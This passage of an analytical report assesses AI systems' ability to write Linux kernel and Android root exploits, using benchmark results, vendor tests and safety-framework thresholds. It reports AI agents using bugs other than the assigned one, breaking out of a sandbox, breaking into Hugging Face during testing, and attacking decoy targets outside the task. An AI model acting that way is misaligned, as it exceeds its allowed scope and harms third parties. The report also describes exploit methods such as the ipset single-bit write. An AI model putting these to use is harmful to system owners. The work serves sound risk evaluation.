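Wang and colleagues used ExploitGym to test the whole path from a crash to root. Of its 898 tasks, 193 involve the Linux kernel, with bugs from kernelCTF and syzbot. The agent gets a description of the bug and a program that triggers it, but not the fix. This table shows how many kernel tasks each AI system solved, and how many of those it solved again when the researchers turned on KASLR and stopped ordinary users from creating user namespaces.

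| AI system | Solved with defenses off | Solved again with defenses on |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 22 (11%) | 8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 12 (6%) | 3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.1 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview solved the most tasks across the whole benchmark, 157 to GPT-5.5's 120, but GPT-5.5 did better on the kernel tasks. Part of that difference could be luck, since each system had only one attempt per task. Even so, the kernel results are a better guide than the overall total to which AI is more useful for kernel exploits.

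Kernel tasks were also harder than the others. Mythos Preview solved about 21% of the tasks on ordinary programs and on Chrome's JavaScript engine, more than three times its rate on the kernel. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to the kernel's shared memory, bugs that depend on timing, and differences between kernel builds.

The percentages probably understate what these systems could do for an attacker. Some of the syzbot bugs may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. If half the kernel tasks were impossible, GPT-5.5 would have solved 23% of the rest. GPT-5.5 also reached its two-hour limit on 36% of all tasks, and Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks when given six hours.

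The rule that the agent must exploit the assigned bug lowers the scores further. Across the benchmark, GPT-5.5 captured the flag in 210 tasks, but in 90 of them it used a different bug. Sometimes an agent decided that the assigned bug was unexploitable and looked for a new one.

All these results come from models with their usual safeguards turned off. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on, GPT-5.5 made no progress toward an exploit on any task. In 88% of cases, the filters blocked it before it used any tools.

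### What the scores with defenses on mean for phones

GPT-5.5's drop from 22 kernel tasks to 8 combines two effects. KASLR makes a bug harder to exploit, while blocking user namespaces can make it unreachable. If an agent failed because it could no longer reach the bug, we can't judge its skill from that failure.

Neither setting quite matches a Pixel phone, where Android apps can't create user namespaces but many kernel addresses are predictable. The closest match would be to block user namespaces and leave KASLR off, which is possible because ExploitGym has a separate switch for each.

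Some of the exploits that beat the defenses would also need a different final step on an Android phone, where their method of replacing the path of the kernel's helper program doesn't work. Wang and colleagues list the lack of Android tasks among the benchmark's limitations.

GPT-5.5 solved 11% of the kernel tasks with defenses off, and we can use this measured rate in the weighted-success formula instead of the invented 60%. Upstream core code accounted for 18% of the bugs in Project Zero's analyses of attacks on Android, so GPT-5.5's success rate on those attackers' mix of bugs could be from 2% to 84%, depending on how many of the other bugs it could exploit. In the partial KEV count, upstream core code accounted for 73% of the bugs, which gives a range of 8% to 35%.

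An attacker who tried GPT-5.5 on 20 bugs drawn at random from ExploitGym's kernel tasks would have about a 91% chance of getting at least one working exploit with defenses off and about a 57% chance with them on.

### Known bugs that the AI could choose

In spring 2026, Anthropic ran a test that was closer to how an attacker would use known bugs. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a list of 100 Linux memory bugs from 2024 and 2025 and asking it to pick the ones it might be able to exploit. The model chose 40, tried to write a root exploit for each without help, and succeeded with more than half of them.

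So Mythos Preview exploited at least 21 of the 100 bugs, compared with 12 of 193 in ExploitGym. Several differences between the tests could explain this. In Anthropic's test, the model could skip bugs that looked hopeless and combine the assigned bug with others, as an attacker would. ExploitGym is the better test of whether an AI can exploit a given bug, but Anthropic's gives a better idea of what an attacker could get from a year or two of public fixes.

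The bugs had been public for over a year, so the model may have seen discussions of them in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the results, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown bugs.

One of their two published examples is a bug in ipset, a part of netfilter that lets an administrator write one firewall rule for a whole set of internet addresses. The kernel can store such a set as a row of bits, one for each address in a range. When someone adds a block of addresses, the kernel checks that the address they gave is inside the range, then rounds it down to the start of the block without checking that the rounded address is still in the range. An attacker can use this to change one bit in memory beyond the end of the row.

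An automated tool had found the bug in November 2024 but labeled it as a bad read, because KASAN reports only the first bad access and the write came just after it. A single-bit write is a very weak primitive, yet Mythos Preview used it to gain root access. Typical bounty tasks require the same kind of work, and bounty researchers know this part of the kernel well.

Both published exploits need NET_ADMIN, a permission that Carlini and colleagues say most hardened machines don't give ordinary users. The exploits would probably still have worked on unpatched Debian or Red Hat systems with default settings, though not from an Android app. Anthropic was also reporting zero-day exploits of similar complexity that needed no special permissions, so this limitation doesn't apply to everything the model could do.

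AI agents have also used a known kernel bug outside a test of this kind. SecurityWeek reported that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents adapted a public exploit and gained root on one of the company's own machines.

### New bugs and remote attacks

Mythos Preview also found and exploited new bugs in Linux. In nearly a dozen cases, it combined two, three or four bugs to gain root. In one, it used the first bug to bypass KASLR, the second to read an important kernel record, and the third to write to freed memory that it had already refilled with an object of its choice. A kernelCTF researcher may do something similar, but a benchmark that assigns one bug per task doesn't test whether an AI can itself find the other bugs it needs.

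All of these exploits started from an ordinary account. The model also found many Linux bugs that an attacker could trigger over a network, but it couldn't turn any of them into a working exploit, even after several thousand scans of the code. Carlini and colleagues attribute this to Linux's layers of defenses. The model did gain root remotely on the FreeBSD operating system, through a 17-year-old overflow bug in its file-sharing server. FreeBSD doesn't randomize the position of its kernel in memory, and the vulnerable code lacked the usual protection against that kind of overflow.

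An attacker using Mythos Preview against Linux would therefore still have needed a way onto the machine, which bounty tasks assume the attacker already has. But the model could help with that too. In one case, people at Anthropic worked with it to combine a browser exploit, a sandbox escape and a privilege escalation exploit into a web page that let an attacker write to the visitor's kernel. Anthropic hasn't named the browser or the operating system because the bugs had no fix. This exploit chain is much closer to a spyware vendor's than anything in ExploitGym, although it is a single case and people took part.

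An AI that does only some of the work can also help experts, as one helped the STAR Labs researcher with CVE-2026-53264, the traffic scheduling bug. A benchmark that counts only finished exploits would not measure that help.

### OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel

The largest published result so far comes from OpenAI. *A thousand fewer paths to root* (November 2026) describes a system the company built that finds kernel bugs, writes exploits for them and drafts the fixes. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Cyber Model Found Ways to Attack Nearly 1,000 Linux Flaws* (2026) identifies the model behind it as GPT-6 Cyber.

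In the Russian news report *$1279 за каждый root. OpenAI натравила ИИ на ядро Linux*, Antipov (2026) describes the main run, which took place in mid-October. One group of agents chose 2.8 million lines of the current kernel to examine, about 7% of the whole. Other agents spent 12 hours looking for bugs in that code and another 30 hours writing programs to trigger them in virtual machines. The agents then tried to turn the confirmed bugs into exploits.

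| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Parts of the code to examine | 5,034 |
| Suspected bugs | 2,308 |
| Bugs the agents could trigger | 1,724 |
| Working root exploits | 1,169 |
| Different bugs behind those exploits | 948 |

The agents also wrote 291 exploits that leaked information from the kernel. The whole run cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for outside customers, or $1,279 for each of the 948 bugs. That cost includes finding each bug, which ExploitGym and kernelCTF's n-day tasks don't require.

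An exploit that reaches root through the wrong bug would distort such a count. In an earlier run, 20 of 200 successful exploits had used the wrong bug, and OpenAI tightened its checks.

The system improved quickly, with the cost per exploited bug falling by more than half between July and October. Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026) reports that the July run, which used an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, exploited 166 bugs for $513,690, or about $3,100 each. The agents also came up with at least ten exploitation techniques that were new to the outside experts OpenAI consulted, so they weren't only recalling published kernelCTF exploits.

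OpenAI compared its costs with the prizes at two hacking contests, Pwn2Own and TyphoonPwn. At those rates, the 948 exploits would be worth between $18.9 million and $66.3 million. No buyer would pay that much, because contest prizes reflect how rare such exploits are, and a seller with hundreds of them would soon drive the price down. Spyware vendors also pay for reliability and stealth, and a successful run on a virtual machine is little evidence of either.

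### Which kernels the exploits worked on

OpenNET's *948 уязвимостей в ядре Linux с подтверждёнными эксплоитами для получения прав root* (2026), another Russian report, gives the most detail about the targets. OpenAI tested the exploits on typical Linux distributions with four common defenses turned on: KASLR, two that stop the kernel from running code in an ordinary program's memory or accessing that memory by accident, and one that checks the size of data the kernel copies to and from programs. The list doesn't include control-flow integrity, which stops many bounty exploits on phones, or the mitigation instance's defenses against refilling freed memory.

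Neither Antipov nor Radar Digital says which parts of the kernel made up the 7%, so some of the 948 bugs may be in drivers. Any such bugs are unlikely to be in the drivers that spyware vendors attack, because the agents examined the common Linux source code and tested their exploits on virtual machines.

OpenAI also tried its exploits in kernelCTF's environment. OpenNET reports that only 21 root exploits worked there, along with 25 that leaked information. If the 21 came from the set of bugs that gave root on a typical distribution, about 98% of that set did not give root in kernelCTF's environment.

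The main reason is probably that kernelCTF's machines run less of the kernel, which OpenNET describes as a reduced attack surface. A typical distribution includes many more optional parts, each with its own bugs. Some of the exploits may also have failed because they relied on details of the distribution's kernel. It isn't clear how hard the agents tried to adapt them to kernelCTF, so more than 21 of the bugs could work there.

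This matters for anyone using bounty results to show that an AI is safe. If an AI fails to find and exploit a new bug on kernelCTF's LTS instance, its developer can't conclude that it would also fail on an ordinary server, which may have dozens of times as many bugs to choose from. The problem is smaller for ExploitGym's kernelCTF tasks, because the agent starts with a bug that somebody has already exploited on kernelCTF's machines.

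OpenAI's system produced 21 exploits in a single run, close to the 26 root exploits that researchers demonstrated at kernelCTF in all of 2026. The comparison somewhat favors the system, since researchers probably had other exploits that lost the race for a slot. But the system was also at a disadvantage, because it had searched a general Linux kernel and not the code that kernelCTF exposes.

Dividing the cost of the whole run by the 21 exploits that worked on kernelCTF gives about $58,000 per exploit, which is in the same range as the bounty's rewards. A run aimed at kernelCTF's code would probably be much cheaper. Still, $1,279 is the price of a root exploit for a typical Linux distribution, and it would be a mistake to quote it for a hardened system or a phone.

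EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) reports that OpenAI rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity and at first gave access only to selected security customers.

The bugs will become public anyway. When the ten-day project ended, Linux developers had fixed 61 of the 948, were preparing patches for another 43, and were discussing 299 in public. Some of this work came from people who had found the same bugs independently. Attackers can see from each fix where the bug was, and an attacker with a weaker AI could try to write an exploit before servers and phones receive the update. *Patch-to-PoC* suggests that the first step, triggering the bug, would often cost a few dollars.

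### AI-written exploits on Android

Only a test on Android would show how many of OpenAI's exploits would work on a phone. Starting with the 21 that worked on kernelCTF and removing those whose bugs an Android app couldn't reach could undercount them, because some of the other 927 bugs may be in code that Android uses and kernelCTF doesn't.

Shehada and Qian ran such a test on known bugs, and it is the most direct evidence about phones. Their agents produced 17 exploits from 152 bugs, a success rate of 11%. GPT-5.5's kernel score in ExploitGym was also 11%, but ExploitGym supplied a program that triggered each bug, so the closer comparison is the 45% of triggered bugs that Shehada and Qian's agents exploited.

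This suggests that current AI can handle many of the differences between a phone and a bounty machine, as long as the bug is in upstream code that an app can reach. It doesn't show how well AI can exploit the graphics and media drivers that are often involved in real attacks on phones.

There is one hint that Mythos Preview can also exploit phone makers' code. Carlini and colleagues mention that it found bugs in closed-source firmware, the software built into a device, that let them root smartphones. The model first reconstructed readable source code from the finished program, then searched it for bugs. Anthropic hasn't said which phones these were, how much help the model needed or what access an attacker would have to start with. An attacker would need the same skill at reconstructing code to study software that chip makers don't publish, such as the microcode in Qualcomm's graphics chips.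 No kernelCTF task requires this skill, because the Linux source code is public.

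## Which attackers would gain from an AI that solves bounty tasks

An AI that writes kernel exploits makes attackers more dangerous only if a lack of exploits is what limits them. The leading spyware vendors already have plenty of exploits, while people with little skill also lack almost everything else an attack requires. The attackers with the most to gain are probably those who can break into machines and run an operation but can't write kernel exploits, such as small spyware firms and well-organized criminal gangs.

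### Surveillance vendors and state agencies

Project Zero's evidence suggests that exploit vendors can already take over the kernel on most Android devices. Their problem is keeping that ability, because an exploit that investigators catch stops working on phones that receive the fix, and the vendor has to replace it.

If AI made kernel exploits cheap to produce, vendors would have less reason to save them for a few important targets. A vendor with ten kernel exploits for a phone would still have nine if one were discovered and patched, so it could sell attacks to more clients. Cheap exploits might therefore increase the number of victims even if they gave vendors no new capabilities.

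Speeding up only the kernel stage would save a limited amount of labor. Even with a ready-made kernel exploit, Project Zero would have needed eight weeks for the audio decoder in its Pixel 9 chain. The exploitation work would have gone only 1.4 times as fast, or 2.1 times as fast on a phone with effective KASLR.

AI may also speed up the other stages, which kernel tasks don't measure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which experts supervised the model but could not give it ideas. In 29 hours, Astra found new bugs in a browser and built an exploit chain that escaped the sandbox. The experts then realized that the test build lacked some of the browser's usual defenses, and Astra took another 12 hours to adapt the chain to the official release.

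Small vendors would gain more than large ones. Some firms may already depend on others for exploits. Wintego's exploit chain, for example, may have come from a supplier that also served other vendors. With a capable AI, such a firm could write its own exploits. But they would have to work from inside a phone's sandbox, so an AI that could only exploit bugs requiring a user namespace would be little help.

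The best-resourced state agencies can probably do what the leading vendors do. An agency that buys finished spyware would still need the exploits used earlier in the attack, the spyware and servers to control it, so cheap kernel exploits alone wouldn't let it stop buying. State espionage groups also often attack network equipment, where they may not need a kernel exploit.

### Criminals

Criminals have access to many machines but usually get root without a kernel exploit of their own. In the earlier invented example of 1,000 hacked servers, a new exploit that worked on every kernel would let attackers get root on 300 servers instead of 250, a 20% increase. Attackers would gain more in cloud services that run many customers' containers on one kernel.

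Criminals could gain as much from getting exploits sooner as from having more of them. Irregular, a company that tests AI systems' hacking abilities, describes a test in *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* in which an OpenAI model had to break out of a sandbox. The model noticed a fix that the sandbox's developers had added to their public code 55 minutes before the test began. It worked out how to exploit the bug in the installed version and captured the flag five hours after the fix appeared. The developers released the fixed version four days later.

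This sandbox wasn't a kernel, but Linux developers also publish fixes before most users can install them. A gang with such an AI could attack well-maintained servers in that interval, without waiting for a researcher to publish an exploit.

More root access would help attackers who are held back by a lack of it. A gang short of machines it can fully control would benefit immediately, but a ransomware gang that can negotiate with only ten victims at a time may earn nothing extra from an eleventh.

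### People with little skill

Anyone can download a public kernel exploit, as the hundreds of copies of Copy Fail show. An attacker with little skill can't fix the exploit when it fails, and often has no account on a machine worth attacking. An AI that solves bounty tasks could fix the exploit but wouldn't get the attacker an account.

Some of these people don't need a kernel exploit. Irregular reports that GPT-5.6 Sol found a flaw, present in several current phone models, that let a malicious app read, change or delete other apps' files. A person who wants to spy on a partner may have the partner's phone long enough to install such an app, and a kernel benchmark would not measure this kind of help.

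AI companies' safeguards probably hold back unskilled users the most. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At Astra's rate, someone who made 20 independent attempts would have an 83% chance of getting at least one answer. But one answer is rarely a working exploit, and OpenAI also uses separate filters and monitors accounts.

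These protections won't help if someone releases an equally capable model without them. In May 2026 Cheng and colleagues predicted that models as capable as Mythos Preview would be widely available in 6 to 12 months, and that exploit development would become "increasingly commoditized". Unskilled attackers would gain most if those models could also find targets and carry out the rest of the attack.

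### What the companies' thresholds require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a model that reaches High, and also during development if the model reaches Critical.

OpenAI's safety framework rates a model Critical for cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI still applied these conditions to Astra in September.

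OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, uses the same conditions for Tier 3, its highest cyber tier. Tier 2 covers models that give small organizations substantial uplift, for example by automating the discovery and exploitation of bugs useful in real operations.

A high kernelCTF score would support a Tier 2 rating, because many of the exploits would work from an ordinary server account. OpenAI would still have to show that small organizations lacked such exploits and could use them. The score would be weaker evidence for Tier 3, because an AI could exploit published bounty bugs in one kind of hardened kernel without being able to find new bugs or attack many critical systems.

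OpenAI acknowledges that passing an evaluation doesn't establish that a model has reached a threshold, although some evaluations can help show that it hasn't. OpenAI's own search of the Linux kernel showed that a low kernelCTF score would be poor evidence that a model is below the threshold.

When OpenAI rated Astra Critical, it considered results from a version of ExploitGym with 186 kernel tasks, but OpenAI's expert-supervised tests matched the threshold more closely. In one of those tests, Astra found several unknown bugs in a hardened operating system and wrote a working local privilege escalation exploit within 12 hours. This result and the browser attack are much better evidence for the Critical rating than a high score on known bugs.

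OpenAI thinks Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may be inflated by recall of known bugs. In one task, Astra failed to exploit CVE-2023-6702, the V8 bug that Mythos Preview had exploited reliably, but then recalled a different known V8 bug, CVE-2024-0517, and used that to run its code. Either bug would serve an attacker, but recalling an old one shows little about how Astra would handle a new one.

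Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* makes the Critical rating less clear-cut. It reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real systems but none in the hardest group, and didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. But OpenAI's experts saw the model take over a hardened browser and operating system, so the two companies may mean different things by "hardened". It is similarly unclear whether KernelCTF's mitigation instance counts as hardened, because its defenses are stronger than a phone's in some ways and weaker in others.

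The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* sets thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. Anthropic would learn little about any of these from a bounty score. Still, according to Cheng and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to develop exploits was one of the main reasons Anthropic initially gave it to selected partners rather than releasing it generally.

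Under the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model reached the cyber threshold if it could give attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause severe additional damage. A bounty score could inform that judgment, but Google DeepMind would also need to estimate who would use the exploits and how much damage they could do.

### Is kernel success an important warning?

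Wang and colleagues call success on kernel tasks "an especially important signal of advanced exploitation capability", partly because a crashed kernel gives an AI agent little information about what went wrong. An agent that succeeds anyway can probably handle other difficult targets that give little feedback. They also point out that a skilled attacker could finish an exploit the AI had only partly built, so even some failed attempts could be useful.

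Critics doubt that this kind of test is good evidence about real operations. ZeroPath's *Introducing CatastropheBench* (2026) argues that tasks based on known bugs make it hard to judge whether AI poses a catastrophic risk to important internet software. ZeroPath offers a competing benchmark, in which the AI must find and exploit new bugs in up-to-date software. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (2025) similarly cautions that hacking puzzles may not fully represent the work of breaking into an organization.

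Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* argues that testing skills separately misses how attackers combine them. Irregular's results for GPT-5.6 Sol support this. The model could do very difficult individual tasks but was unreliable at organizing an attack, making it work in practice and avoiding detection.

Astra later succeeded in every attempt at Irregular's separate exploitation tasks, but in only 52% of attempts at avoiding detection, almost the same as Sol. An AI can therefore get better at exploits without getting better at stealth. But Irregular also found that Astra averaged 59% success on long simulated attacks, up from Sol's 27%, so the weakness in running operations may not last.

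Some of the best-known doubts about Mythos Preview concerned a different skill, finding bugs. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses a claim by the startup AISLE that even small, freely available models could recognize several of the bugs Anthropic had used to showcase Mythos Preview. The lead maintainer of curl, a widely used data-transfer program, was also unimpressed. Mythos Preview had found one minor flaw in curl's heavily checked code and raised four false alarms.

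Epoch AI, a research group, replied that these examples showed earlier AI was already good at finding bugs. It still concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in writing exploits, about seven months ahead of the previous trend. That is a good answer to claims that the model's exploit-writing is hype, but not to critics who doubt that benchmarks reflect real operations, because Epoch AI calculated the trend from about fifteen benchmarks.

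Both sides could be right about different attackers. A ransomware gang that already runs its own operations may need only the exploit, so an AI's poor organization and stealth would do little to protect the gang's victims. A beginner would need the AI to handle the whole attack, so the critics' doubts apply much more strongly to beginners.

### What a more representative test would contain

Some parts of a better test already exist. Irregular's *FrontierCyber* uses physical phones with their normal defenses, and some tasks start from an ordinary app. In one, the AI has to copy a file from the phone's Downloads folder without being told how. Models looked for a more privileged component they could trick into reading the file. An attacker might well do the same, but such a test doesn't show whether the AI can take over the kernel. To show that, the task would have to require kernel control,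 as Shehada and Qian's test did.

The following table lists what a representative test of kernel attacks on phones would need.

| Feature | Cost | Misuse risk |
|---|---|---|
| Phones or faithful emulation | Racks of phones and a way to reset them; emulation is cheaper per run but hard to build | An agent might use a phone's radios to reach other systems |
| Vendor drivers | Specialists and vulnerable software for each chip | Exploits may still work on phones waiting for fixes |
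| An ordinary app's starting position | Low, because virtual phones already provide it | An attacker could put a stolen exploit into a malicious app |
| Unseen builds | New tasks every few months | The agent may produce exploits for bugs nobody has fixed |
| One scored attempt | More tasks for a precise result | Stolen exploits would be more reliable |
| Tasks weighted by real attacks | Little computing, but good data are scarce | Low, though detailed results would show which drivers AI can exploit |

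The phones might be affordable. Testing five AI systems on 50 tasks, with 12 hours for each attempt, would take 3,000 hours of phone time, or five days with 25 phones running continuously. Resets and broken phones would add to this, and building the tasks would probably cost far more than running them.

Testers should let the AI practice on a copy of the phone, as a spyware vendor would, and then score one attempt on a phone it hasn't used. This would test reliability, but each result would be only a success or a failure. If an AI succeeded on 30% of 50 tasks, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points either way, and reducing it to about 6 points would take 200 tasks. Testers could record partial progress separately.

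Testers have to compromise between realism and safety when choosing bugs. An AI may have read about old bugs in training, but an exploit for a recent one could work on many people's phones for months. Testers could use bugs already fixed on most phones, keep the tasks private, and build new kernel versions on which a memorized exploit would fail. This would show whether the AI can adapt an exploit, though it might still have remembered the method.

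For V8, OpenAI chose 20 newer bugs that became public after Astra's training data ended. During the tests, Astra also discovered and used two unreported bugs, which OpenAI then had to report to V8's maintainers. Anyone testing an AI on a current phone should expect to have to report new bugs too.

Irregular accounts for software changes by freezing the versions, goals and starting positions in a dated snapshot. It still compares only models it tests at the same time, because a bug unknown in June may have a public exploit by September. A phone benchmark would need the same rule if it included new bugs.

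The agent could also attack something outside the test. In July 2026, agents running ExploitGym broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI later used ExploitGym's hardest tasks in a simulation with decoy targets. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI uses a newer version of ExploitGym that keeps the test environment offline. Phones are harder to isolate because they have cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth radios, so testers would need to disable these or keep the phones in a shielded room.
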